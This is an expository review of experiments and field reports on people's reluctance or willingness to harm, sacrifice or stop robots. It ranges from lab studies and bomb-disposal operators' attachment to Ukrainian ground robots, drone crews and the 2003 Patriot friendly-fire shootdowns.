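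The participants showed compassion for the robot, but with urging all 20 went to the maximum of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, where the victim sat in the same room, only 40% went that far. A sample of 20 with no refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14%, still well below the 60% who refused in Milgram's version.

The comparison is rough, because Bartneck and Hu did not test a human victim and relied on Milgram's results from another country and generation. Some participants may also have doubted that electricity could hurt a robot. Milgram's best-known figure is 65%, from a version in which the victim was out of sight, but even against that figure a result of 20 out of 20 would be very unlikely by chance. Mel Slater and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a virtual character, and 17 of the 23 people who could see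 it gave the highest shock. People seem to hurt machines and simulations more readily than they hurt each other.

Because everyone reached the maximum, the experiment could not show who was more reluctant. Bartneck and Hu therefore designed a harsher one. For three minutes, 25 students used a flashlight to guide a Crawling Microbug, a cheap kit robot that moves towards light. Some of the robots steered well, and the others had a badly adjusted sensor. A computer then told every student that their robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes to the next generation.

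Bartneck and Hu recorded damage to all 25 robots, although three refusals in a row would have ended the session. Six robots were almost completely destroyed, and 11 others had lost at least one piece. One student objected that "the robot is innocent," and another called the procedure inhumane. In the few videos with usable sound, nearly everyone giggled or laughed towards the end, much as some of Milgram's participants had.

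The clumsy robots received about three times as many blows as the capable ones, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence of mercy towards the more intelligent machine, because the level of damage did not clearly differ and one heavy blow can itself be a mercy killing. Students may also have hit the capable robot less because they thought it was more expensive. Hesitation before the first blow would have been more informative, but Bartneck and Hu could not measure it because a faulty camera recorded no sound for two thirds of the participants.

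### A name and a backstory

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, measured hesitation. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small, insect-like toy robot, and then strike it with a mallet. Some participants first read that the robot was called Frank and was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red, and the experimenter told them to strike "Frank". Others read that "this object" had been around the lab for months and had behaved oddly since it got out of the building, and the rest read nothing.

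People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds after the story about Frank, 6.1 seconds after the story about the nameless object, and 3.5 seconds with no story. The longer delay therefore did not require a name. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of a name, because the Frank story added a name, a personality and the pronoun "he" together.

The evidence for these delays is weaker than it looks. Darling and colleagues tested only whether stories made people slower, and both results narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would have put both at about 9%. The effect was much clearer when the toy lay still:

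| | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Toy lay still | 6.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Toy moved | 5.1 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

Movement alone made no significant difference, although researchers often assume that lifelike movement makes people care about a robot. Darling and colleagues found the pattern in the table only after the fact. They suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about its adventures, or that people who dislike insects reacted differently.

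Darling and colleagues' best evidence that sympathy caused some of the hesitation comes from a personality questionnaire. People in the upper half for empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion, hesitated for 6.4 seconds, and those in the lower half for 3.6 seconds. With a motionless toy, more compassionate people hesitated longer if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they had read nothing (−0.12). Worry about breaking something valuable would not obviously produce that pattern. They counted each refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation but do not report how many people refused.

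Sympathy only partly explains why people hesitate to harm a robot. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, 65 people aged 18 to 83 spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. The experimenter then gave them safety goggles and a mallet and asked them to hit the robot hard on the head once, explaining that it was shatterproof. As soon as they stood up, the experimenter stopped them and asked what they had been thinking. Some had felt sympathy for the robot. Others had worried about the cost, doubted that the experimenter was serious, needed time to take in the instruction, or felt the pressure of authority.

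Darling has also seen people refuse outright to harm a robot. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* describes a workshop she ran with Hannes Gassert, in which small groups each played for an hour with a Pleo, a baby dinosaur robot that cries and struggles when held upside down. The organisers then asked them to attack it with an axe, and nobody would. They also refused to destroy another group's Pleo to save their own. One person finally destroyed a Pleo, after a long hesitation, when Darling threatened to have all of them smashed. This was a demonstration with no comparison group, and people may refuse in front of friends because their friends are refusing. But it clearly showed that people can refuse to hurt a robot when it is charming enough and the reason for hurting it is weak enough.

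### Why people feel bad and do it anyway

In most of these experiments, participants feel uncomfortable but comply, and the simple model of the decision can be adapted to explain why. Let A be how bad it feels to harm the robot, and let D be how bad it feels to disobey, including the awkwardness, the spoilt experiment and the fear of looking silly. A participant feels uncomfortable if A is above zero, but refuses only if A is larger than D. When an experimenter stands in the room repeating the instruction, D may exceed A for everybody, so all the participants can feel uncomfortable and still obey.

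The model predicts that the same people will stop harming the robot if given an acceptable way out. Research by Wieringa at Radboud University in the Netherlands fits this prediction. In some of her tests, participants had to shake a robot violently. According to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*, most had no trouble shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose to do a boring task instead. They made a small but real sacrifice to spare a machine. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot* reports that Wieringa also found people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can simulate distress.

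According to Oberlender and Erel, Wieringa and colleagues reported in 2023 that participants felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an object that did not respond to them. Guilt felt afterwards cannot have prevented the act, but it might make someone less willing the next time. Wieringa's participants were less willing to shake a robot again if it had seemed to suffer.

People's comfort with harming a robot also depends on how they do it. In *Punishable AI*, Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) asked 20 people to teach a six-legged robot to stay on a path by scolding it, then dazzling it with a flashlight, and finally snapping off its legs. The robot actually walked at random and learned nothing. Participants preferred the more abstract punishments and felt uncomfortable with the more human-like ones. A procedure that feels technical may therefore be easier to carry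 out than one that resembles hurting a person, even if both do the same damage.

People can also feel sorry for a robot while believing that it feels nothing. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), one person who watched videos of humans abusing robots felt "a bit sad for some reason" despite believing that the robot had no feelings. Someone with that belief can use it to justify harming the robot. Milgram's participants thought they were shocking a person and had no such justification, yet many of them obeyed too, while showing far more distress. Compliance is therefore poor evidence that people saw the robot as a mere object, and discomfort is poor evidence that they would refuse to harm it.

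In all the laboratory studies with an insistent experimenter, the experimenter pressed participants to harm the robot. An employer could also press people to keep a machine running, and these experiments give no reason to expect that people would resist that pressure better.

### Children who watched a robot protest

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, studied what children think when someone else mistreats a robot. Ninety children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. It showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A second experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and ordered it into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter led it in by the arm.

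In the interview that followed, 54% of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person in a similar situation and none for a broom. The share objecting to Robovie's treatment was 57% among 9-year-olds, 70% among 12-year-olds and 37% among 15-year-olds. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which children had to give a moral reason and hold that the treatment would be wrong even in a country where it was customary. For Robovie, 31% passed this test, compared with 74% for the person.

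Many of the children sympathized with Robovie but also saw it as property. While 88% agreed with its complaint that it should have been able to finish its turn, only 14% thought nobody could own it and 11% thought nobody could sell it. So people who object to treating a machine unkindly may still accept its owner's right to decide what happens to it. When asked to imagine aliens crushing Robovie for recycling, 79% objected. Kahn and colleagues did not ask about switching it off.

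Few children said anything while the experimenter was putting Robovie away. The researchers recorded brief remarks from 1% of them and longer ones from 3%, including exclamations such as "Woah!" Children rarely challenge an adult they have just met, so their silence is not strong evidence of indifference. It does show that the judgements children give in an interview can differ greatly from how they act during the event. The children also had no decision to make, which limits what the study can show about stopping a machine.

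Adults' judgements similarly differ from their acts. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 video clips of violence and abuse against a robot or a human, and found no significant difference in how moral viewers thought the behaviour was. If viewers really see the two as equally wrong, it is hard to explain why all 20 people in the shock experiment gave a robot the maximum shock. But the viewers did not have to disobey an experimenter, and they may have been condemning the bully's character more than the damage to the robot. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, the mistreatment of a four-legged robot drew disgust and shame directed at the humans responsible.

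### Sacrificing a robot to save people

None of the robots in these experiments endangered anyone, and sparing them caused at most a little boredom or embarrassment. Researchers have used imagined dilemmas to study choices in which human lives are at stake. In 2019 Nijssen and colleagues asked adults whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a human-looking robot or a machine-like robot, and some participants read a description that gave it human qualities.

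*Caring About Robots* (2019) summarises the two experiments. Participants sacrificed robots more readily than humans, but some would not sacrifice a robot even to save people. They were less willing when the robot looked human or was described in humanising terms. In the second experiment, describing a robot as having feelings protected it more than describing it as having agency, the ability to act on its own initiative. LMU, the German university where one of the researchers works, used the headline *Robot saved, people take the hit*, which describes the exceptions rather than the usual choice.

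In *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), the robot that participants protected was presented as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions. If that were true, its interests would matter morally, and hesitating to destroy it would be reasonable. The results therefore show that people give weight to a robot's suffering when told that it can suffer, but not that they would assume this on their own. They also do not measure attachment, because participants only read about a robot they did not know.

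Real emergencies would differ from these scenarios in ways that could make people either more or less willing to sacrifice a robot. Someone who accepts a robot's feelings as part of a story may doubt them when they see the wires of an actual machine. Participants can also appear kind by sparing an imaginary robot without giving anything up. These differences suggest that people would sacrifice real robots more readily. But Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) note that abstract dilemmas may encourage more utilitarian reasoning, meaning a comparison of total harms. A person who calmly chooses to save the larger number of lives on a questionnaire might hesitate with a pleading robot in front of them. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

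Newer work has focused on moral judgement. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) asked people to imagine robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Some participants read that people send these robots to places too dangerous for humans, such as radioactive mines. All participants then rated their moral concern for the robots. The scenario sets a robot's survival against human safety, but participants did not have to choose between them.

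*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) suggests that a robot's appearance can affect people's reactions more than their moral outlook does. Participants watched someone tear the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. Those who valued tradition and social order mostly reacted with curiosity and detachment, and many dismissed the matter because the robot was just a machine. Participants with more progressive values also rejected special protection for the robot and pointed to existing property law. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* found more empathy and stronger condemnation as robots became more human-like. If these reactions carry over to decisions, designers could make people more willing to sacrifice a robot by giving it a less human body.

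### Teams that became attached to their robots

*Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams* (You and Robert, 2018) reports an experiment that measured attachment without harming the robots. It studied 57 teams that worked with robots capable of physical action. Teams became more attached when they identified with their robots and when they identified with the team. More attached teams performed better and were more viable, meaning better able to keep working together.

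The link between attachment to a robot and good team performance is some evidence against the assumption that emotion gets in the way of work. It is less certain that the attachment causes the good performance. An experimenter can encourage people to identify with a robot but cannot assign them an attachment to it, and teams may grow fond of their robots because their work is going well. Good performance also doesn't show what an attached team would do if its robot became dangerous.

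You's *People work better with robots when they see them as teammates* advises managers not to let the bond become too strong when a team needs a robot only for a short time. Team members could feel loss afterwards, and too much attachment might make them work less well with other robots. The warning is plausible, but it goes beyond what the experiment tested.

No experiment described here drew on a bond older than a single session. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of people with longer histories, based on more than 3,000 forum posts about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. One owner called his AIBO part of the family. Members treated AIBO as a social being in 59% of cases, but gave it moral standing in only 12% of posts, for instance by suggesting that it had rights or deserved respect. They were not answering a questionnaire, so many may have held views they never wrote down. Still, it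 seems that people can love a robot dog without thinking they owe it much. Bartneck and Hu observe that people switch AIBO off when it bores them, which they could not do with a real dog.

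## Interviews and field reports from military operators of ground robots and drones

Unlike the laboratory participants, a bomb-disposal technician may work with the same robot for months and can get someone killed by making a wrong decision about it. But almost all the evidence about military operators comes from what they later told interviewers and reporters. Nobody appears to have watched them decide whether to risk, stop or abandon a machine they were fond of.

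### Interviews with bomb-disposal personnel

The most thorough account is Julie Carpenter's dissertation *The Quiet Professional* (2013). Carpenter interviewed 23 people, 22 men and one woman, who had used robots in bomb disposal for the US military. The robots were small tracked or wheeled vehicles with cameras and a gripping arm, and operators steered them remotely from a safer distance.

Between March and August 2011 she advertised on Facebook and LinkedIn, wrote to members of ordnance companies, and put up flyers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee shops near bases. She had not planned to study only bomb-disposal personnel, but her first contact came from that community, and her best source of volunteers was referrals from earlier participants, who may have recommended people who thought like them. The flyers also described the research as being about "human-robot teams", which could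 have encouraged people to talk about a robot as a teammate.

Participants received $35 for a session of about an hour. They first completed a questionnaire about their careers and earlier experience of robots. Carpenter then interviewed them for about 40 minutes, using 12 prepared questions, though she was free to pursue whatever else came up. She held nine of the interviews in coffee shops and the other 14 over Skype. She asked people what a robot was at both the beginning and the end, to check that their answers were consistent. Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student then read the transcripts separately, labelled recurring ideas, compared their labels and grouped them into themes.

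The first of two themes was teamwork among humans. Participants described their colleagues as family and placed great weight on trust and constant discussion. Junior members could question a plan during a mission, and afterward the whole team discussed what it might have done differently. Participants seldom described working with a robot in these terms, which suggests that their bonds with robots were weaker than those with colleagues. An Air Force sergeant whom Carpenter calls Ben said he felt a sense of loss when something happened to a robot, but far less than he would feel if a friend were wounded.

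Carpenter called her second theme the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. All the participants defined a robot as a tool or machine, but many also talked about theirs as if it were something more, and they knew this was contradictory. They relied on the robots to keep them alive, yet the robots continually irritated them.

Some operators described the robot as an extension of themselves or, in one soldier's case, of his hands. An experienced Marine said you could tell an operator's attitudes from the way the robot worked. Others treated the robot as a mascot or pet. Wade, an Army staff sergeant, named his robot Fido and looked after it as well as he did his team. A third group spoke to or about the robot as if it were a person. Brady, an Army sergeant, called his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled explosives apart. Connor's team slept in their truck with the robot in the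 centre aisle, and the youngest team member named the robot Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle with at night.

Operators also felt emotions other than affection, and for some these were the main ones. Aaron, another soldier, said that "if we felt anything towards the robot, it would be anger and frustration." His robots lost radio contact, and sometimes one would start spinning in circles on its way to a bomb for no reason he could find. An Air Force sergeant had so little confidence in his robot that he doubted its use in a real emergency. People who have seen a machine fail this often are unlikely to overtrust it, however fond of it they are.

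Operators also had mixed feelings after losing a robot. Jed, a Navy senior chief, listed anger that someone had blown it up, worry about losing a capability, some melancholy, and happiness that the bomb had destroyed the robot and not his team. He ended with "Poor little fella." Part of his worry was that he was one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. Wade similarly said he took such good care of Fido because if anything happened to the robot, it would be his turn.

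Distress at losing a bomb-disposal robot may therefore come from practical dependence rather than attachment. Whether the operator would accept a replacement helps to tell the two apart. Brady did not expect to miss a specific robot, because his unit had spares. When a bomb destroyed Danielle, Connor's team replaced the robot and voted on names for its successors. Both men's teams had named their robots, but neither man described grieving for one irreplaceable machine, as a strict definition of attachment requires.

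### Whether the feelings changed their decisions

Carpenter reports that the operators said the chance of losing a robot did not affect their decisions. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said, "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable."

When Carpenter asked Brady whether danger to a robot had ever affected his decision-making, he said "yes and no". He would much rather have a robot than a colleague in a bomb suit pull on a suspicious object when nobody knew what would happen. But every robot had its own quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another. His reservation was therefore practical, and a replacement that handled identically would have removed it.

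Brady was also comparing a robot with a human being, and only extraordinary affection would lead someone to favour the robot. Affection could more easily change a decision when the options are closer in value, such as when a team can send either of two robots or wait an hour for better equipment. In an IEEE Spectrum article on Carpenter's work, Evan Ackerman raised the possibility that a team might hold back a favourite robot from a risky job even if it was the best machine for it. He added that he was not claiming this happened, and that soldiers said it did not.

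It is hard to know how far to believe operators who deny that fondness for a robot made them hesitate, because admitting it would mean admitting that they had put their colleagues in danger. Bomb-disposal culture also discourages displays of weakness, and several of Carpenter's participants described deliberately setting emotion aside during a mission and dealing with it later, if at all. Many did admit to affection and sadness, usually with a joke. But admitting to sadness when a robot blew up is much easier than admitting to sending the wrong robot because they liked the other one, so their openness about the first does not make their denial of the second much more credible.

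An operator may also be wrong about his own motives. If he waits an extra minute before sending in a favourite robot, he can easily believe he was checking the route. Carpenter's sample of 23 was also small and not random. Even if 23 randomly chosen operators had all truthfully said that affection never influenced them, the true share of operators it influenced could be as high as about 12%.

She wrote in the dissertation that she had less information on whether social feelings towards robots strongly influenced decisions or mission outcomes, and recommended further research. Her interviews provide good evidence that some operators develop real, though limited, affection for robots, but much weaker evidence about its effects. The interviews also concern decisions to send a robot into danger, and she did not report asking anyone about stopping a robot that had itself become dangerous.

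### How headlines changed the finding

The University of Washington announced the research under the title *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. Doree Armstrong, who wrote the release, accurately reported that soldiers said attachment had not affected their performance, and presented the danger as something Carpenter wondered about. Carpenter made a stronger claim in an interview for the release: "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." Her participants had not told her this, although it may be true.

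Press coverage soon dropped the caution. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented its headline claim as Carpenter's conclusion. Business Insider's *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals* (2013) emphasized mourning. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* also led with a funeral, but its reporter noted the small sample and wrote that the soldiers were entirely willing to send their robots into minefields.

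Carpenter told the university's press office that some soldiers would talk about their anger at losing an important tool and then add that they had held a funeral for it. But the elaborate ceremony that people usually have in mind comes from an anonymous Reddit user quoted by Ackerman. The user said that some infantrymen he had worked with in Iraq lost a MARCbot, a cheap scouting robot that resembles a remote-controlled toy truck with a camera on a long neck. He said they awarded it a Purple Heart, the American medal for those wounded or killed in action, and a Bronze Star, and gave it a full burial with a 21-gun salute at Camp Taji. He added that some people got upset about it.

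Roberto González (2022) gives a more detailed account of a robot burial at Taji than earlier versions of the story. He describes a bugler, an open grave and 114-degree heat, and reports that the robot was called Boomer and had served its team for years. González may have had other witnesses, so the extra detail isn't necessarily invented. Still, readers who meet the story in several places could easily mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

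There probably were a few robot funerals, but it is less clear how seriously the mourners took them. When a bomb destroyed a robot that one of Ben's friends was operating, colleagues brought the remains back to base and put up a sign with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" The joke depends on treating the robot as a comrade while knowing that it isn't one. A burial with full honours could contain the same mixture of grief and mockery. Funerals also come after the decision that matters, which is whether to risk the robot, and the mourned robots had generally been in danger because a soldier sent them there.

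### The anecdotes in Garreau's report

Many of the other well-known stories come from Joel Garreau's *Bots on The Ground* (2007), a long report in the *Washington Post*. It describes robots being given promotions and medals, but not funerals. Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren* does describe a funeral. That article is based largely on interviews with Peter Singer, a defence analyst who wrote *Wired for War* (2009).

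Ted Bogosh, a Marine who ran a robot repair shop near Baghdad, told Garreau about a bomb-disposal technician who brought in the remains of his robot, Scooby-Doo, in a small box. The largest piece was the head, which had a list of the robot's missions painted on it. The technician was visibly upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back rather than a new robot.

The technician is the clearest example of attachment in these accounts because he refused a substitute. In Live Science's version, he also has tears in his eyes. Yet the list on Scooby-Doo's head shows that the team had kept sending the robot out. Either the technician's affection had never been strong enough to keep the robot away from bombs, or his affection had grown because the robot kept coming back. Bogosh compared the robot to a pet dog that attacks a bomb, returns, and attacks again.

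Another team's favourite was "Sgt. Talon", named after its model. Michael Maxson, a sergeant in a bomb-disposal company, said the team always wanted it as their main robot because nothing bad ever happened while it was working. They promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts" for the explosions it had survived. The team's fondness for Sgt. Talon went together with using it more, which is the opposite of Ackerman's worry, and seems to have come from its record.

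Fondness could also lead an operator to miss a warning sign. Maxson's robot once broke down during a mission, and a bomb destroyed the robot sent in its place. "It's like he shut down because he knew something bad would happen," Maxson said. He may have been joking, but an operator who took the idea seriously would be mistaking a fault for good judgement.

Garreau opened with a test at Yuma, Arizona, of a robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. Mark Tilden, a robotics physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had built the robot, which was about five feet long and modelled on a stick insect. It lost a leg with each explosion, then got up and continued on the remaining legs. Tilden was delighted when it was dragging itself along on its last leg, but the Army colonel in charge ordered a halt and called the test inhumane.

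Sympathy made the colonel intervene, and he had no trouble giving the order because stopping the robot spared it. In the simple model of the decision, his A was negative, and he stopped the machine when letting it continue posed little or no danger to people. Nothing suggests that he had any history with the robot, so he acted out of pity rather than attachment. People often tell this story as evidence that sympathy for robots could interfere with military work, and it could, since a halt in a real minefield would leave mines in the ground for soldiers to step on. The account is Tilden's, and the colonel might have described his reasons differently.

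The Reddit user whom Ackerman quoted described a more urgent case. While his team was clearing a bomb from a bridge over the Tigris, their Talon robot turned and drove towards the only gap in the guard rail. The operator had lost radio contact and was frantically shutting down the system to stop it. The Talon stopped with about a third of its length over the water. A smaller robot, already named Danny DeVito, attached a rope so that the team could haul the Talon back, and then tore the bomb apart.

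Nobody hesitated to shut the Talon down, but here too the shutdown protected the robot. The team also sent the named robot to do the dangerous work. A case in which an operator had to destroy a favourite robot because it was heading for a crowd would be more informative, but neither Garreau nor Carpenter reports one.

Operators come to a repair shop when their robots have just been destroyed, and reporters remember the man who brought his robot's remains in a box better than the man who calmly accepted a replacement. Paul Varian, a former Army warrant officer who worked for the military's robot programme, told Garreau that his shop kept cold drinks and a satellite phone for technicians returning from missions in which the bomb could have killed them. Some of the distress seen in these shops may have been shock at a narrow escape rather than attachment to the robot.

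### Ground robots in Ukraine

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan involved thousands of ground robots. Ukraine now uses them on a larger scale, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded along routes that enemy drones have made too dangerous for people. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat*, the number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026. They carried out more than 9,000 missions that March. Euromaidan Press later reported nearly 17,000 supply and evacuation runs in June.

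Commanders tend to describe the loss of a robot as a success. In RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026), an officer with the callsign Witcher, who built a robot unit in the 32nd Mechanized Brigade, said his unit had lost 38 machines and added, "But that means 38 living people." The count can't be literally correct, since some soldiers would have survived the same trips and some trips would have endangered several at once. But someone who sees each wreck as a life saved has little reason to feel guilty about sending the next robot. ArmyInform's *Human life is more important than a piece of metal* (2026) describes an incident in another unit, where a robot carrying a wounded soldier fell at a dam, and troops from a nearby position picked the man up and took him onwards.

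These robots also don't last long enough for many operators to become familiar with them. Witcher's unit had completed just over 500 missions, about 13 for every robot lost. He said that five robots need ten pilots working in rotation, so nobody has a robot to himself the way Wade had Fido.

Yet Ukrainian crews do risk their lives to recover robots. Witcher's men drive up to a stranded machine, hook on a cable, cut its track and tow it away. Russian forces expect them and sometimes land a drone beside a disabled robot to wait for them. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV* describes a soldier driving a recovery platform into the danger zone, loading a damaged robot onto it and returning safely. Singer told Live Science about an earlier case in which an American bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to fetch a robot.

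The 25th Airborne Brigade's reasons for recovering damaged robots sound partly affectionate and partly practical. Vlad Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their "Wounded" Robot Comrade From the Frontline* reports that, in a video of its recovery missions, the brigade called the robots "our brothers-in-arms" and said it did not leave the wounded behind. It also called them "expensive assets" that often become expendable, and said they still had missions to complete. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian troops show evacuation of damaged ground robots from outskirts of Pokrovsk* quotes the brigade's explanation as "we value our resources." The practical explanation deserves at least as much weight, because a brigade making a video for the public has reasons to use the language of comradeship whatever its soldiers feel.

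Purchase price alone does not explain the risks very well. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the cost of one armed ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, and few commanders would knowingly trade a soldier for that sum. But the crew of a front-line robot has also put work into it, usually raising the chassis, welding on protection and fitting a Starlink satellite terminal. One crew told Asia Times that adapting a new machine takes about a week.

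Scarcity is a better explanation. Ukraine's Defence Ministry contracted 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for the previous year, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). Even so, Witcher said that everyone wanted them and that the biggest problem was waiting for deliveries. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* likewise describes a brigade short of robots and people. When a robot gets stuck, the brigade's soldiers have to walk several kilometres under threat from drones.

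A crew with no feelings about its robots could still sensibly go under fire to recover one if it had no replacement. Suppose the recovered robot will complete another 13 supply trips that soldiers would otherwise have to make themselves. Even if the recovery is five times as dangerous as one such trip, it reduces the total risk to the unit. If the crew has a spare robot in the truck, the recovery saves only money, and the same risk looks foolish.

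One morning Witcher and two comrades, Swede and Joker, went out to retrieve two robots that had broken down on their way to a wounded soldier. When they saw that the robots would go no further, they saved only the cameras and the Starlink, which they cut off, and left the rest. Then they missed their transport and came under rocket fire. On the way back, with 15 kilometres still to walk, Witcher feared that Swede's bad legs would give out. He suggested that they leave the salvaged equipment behind too, and that Swede wait for a vehicle to take him out with the wounded man. Swede refused, because the three had come together and would leave together.

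The men in this story were loyal to each other but treated the robots as a source of valuable parts, and Witcher was ready to abandon those too. Other crews and commanders also limit the risk to people where they can. One of Witcher's platoon commanders would not let his men approach a stuck robot until a drone had checked the area. The unit once left a robot for two days before recovering it, which they probably would not have done if they had been desperate to rescue a friend. The crew that spoke to Asia Times sends a second robot, "Mr. Hook", to drag back the first.

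Crews may also be fond of the robots they find useful, and soldiers speaking to a reporter might find usefulness easier to talk about. To separate the motives, a researcher would need to know whether crews take the same risks for a robot when an equivalent one is available, or greater risks for an old favourite than for a newly delivered machine. Nobody seems to have collected that information. For now, scarcity and the lives that a working robot can save are enough to explain most of what the crews do.

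### Crews of remotely piloted aircraft

Crews of large military drones have less opportunity to bond with one machine. They commonly fly an aircraft in shifts, and a separate team near the runway handles take-off and landing, so a pilot in Nevada may never touch the aircraft he flies. Tom Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel, told Garreau that he had long wanted to paint a mouth and eyes on the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone the size of a small jet. He thought it looked like a blind mole and that people would find it easier to deal with if it had some character, although bomb-disposal teams had named their robots without any such help from a designer.

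Most research on drone crews has been about how the work affects them. For his study *From a Distance* (2015), Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer, questioned more than a hundred Predator and Reaper crew members about killing and found that many had strong emotional reactions despite being far from the target. *Waging War from Remote Cubicles* (2022), by Madeleine Rauch and Shahzad Ansari, draws on interviews and on personal diaries, which can record feelings closer to the event than an interview years later. The crews in their study were far from the war, but their cameras brought them close to the people they watched, whom they might follow through ordinary life and then have to kill.

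Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms matching the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They compared this with rates of 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, and found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments. Other surveys of drone crews have found exhaustion from long hours, changing shifts and too few staff.

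None of these researchers measured a bond with the aircraft. The closeness they describe is to the people on the screen or the troops the crew is protecting. If a pilot can't sleep because he killed a man, that doesn't show that he cares what happens to the Reaper. His distress might make him quicker to call off a strike, or it might numb him, but neither reaction would come from attachment to a machine. Drone crews' trauma is therefore not evidence of emotional bonds with military robots, although some writers cite it as such.

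The one vivid account of a pilot's connection to the aircraft itself concerns self-extension. Greg Harbin, an Air Force captain, was in Hungary flying an early Predator over the Bosnian city of Mostar when its engine failed. On his screen he saw it spiralling towards a school. He used the remaining battery power to pull it out of the spiral and steer it to an airstrip run by French forces, where he deliberately crashed it on the runway to keep it from hitting their transport planes. As the ground rushed up, he found himself feeling under his office chair for an ejection lever.

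Part of Harbin's mind was in the aircraft, or at least his training as a fighter pilot had taken over, but he still destroyed it on purpose. His self-extension seems to have accompanied fast and skilful control. If self-extension generally made operators protect their aircraft as they would their own bodies, it would probably have interfered with the crash. However, this is one man's story, told years afterwards, and he was choosing between a machine and a great many people.

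### Drones that their own side destroyed

Harbin crashed the Predator on his own initiative. Air forces have also destroyed or ditched much more expensive drones. In September 2009 a US crew lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards the northern border. An American F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out the drone's engine. The Reaper's operators then regained their link to it and flew it into a mountain.

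In March 2023 two Russian fighter jets intercepted a Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and one of them struck its propeller. The American crew brought the drone down in the water. A Reaper costs around $30 million, about a thousand times as much as one of the more expensive Ukrainian ground robots, but American officials said this one could no longer fly properly, so the crew gave up little by ditching it.

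These cases show that forces will destroy a valuable machine when they see a strong enough reason. They provide little evidence about attachment, because nobody asked the crews how they felt about the aircraft, and commanders who had never flown it may have made or approved the decision. The F-15E's crew presumably had no bond with the Reaper. The public accounts would not show whether an operator hesitated for 20 seconds. Both aircraft were also in obvious trouble. Recognising the need to intervene is much harder when a system appears to be working normally, as it did to the crews of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

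## Trust in automation and failures to override it

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers track and classify objects and can launch interceptor missiles with very little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. No investigator reported that the crews were fond of their equipment. Trust, time pressure and obedience can apparently keep people from stopping a machine even when they feel no affection for it, so anyone who blames attachment for a similar failure has to rule these out first.

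### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their screen, heading straight for them. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

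Almost everything the crew could check agreed with the symbol. The computer's criteria were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet coming in to land happened to fit them. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had no codes for a second, simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

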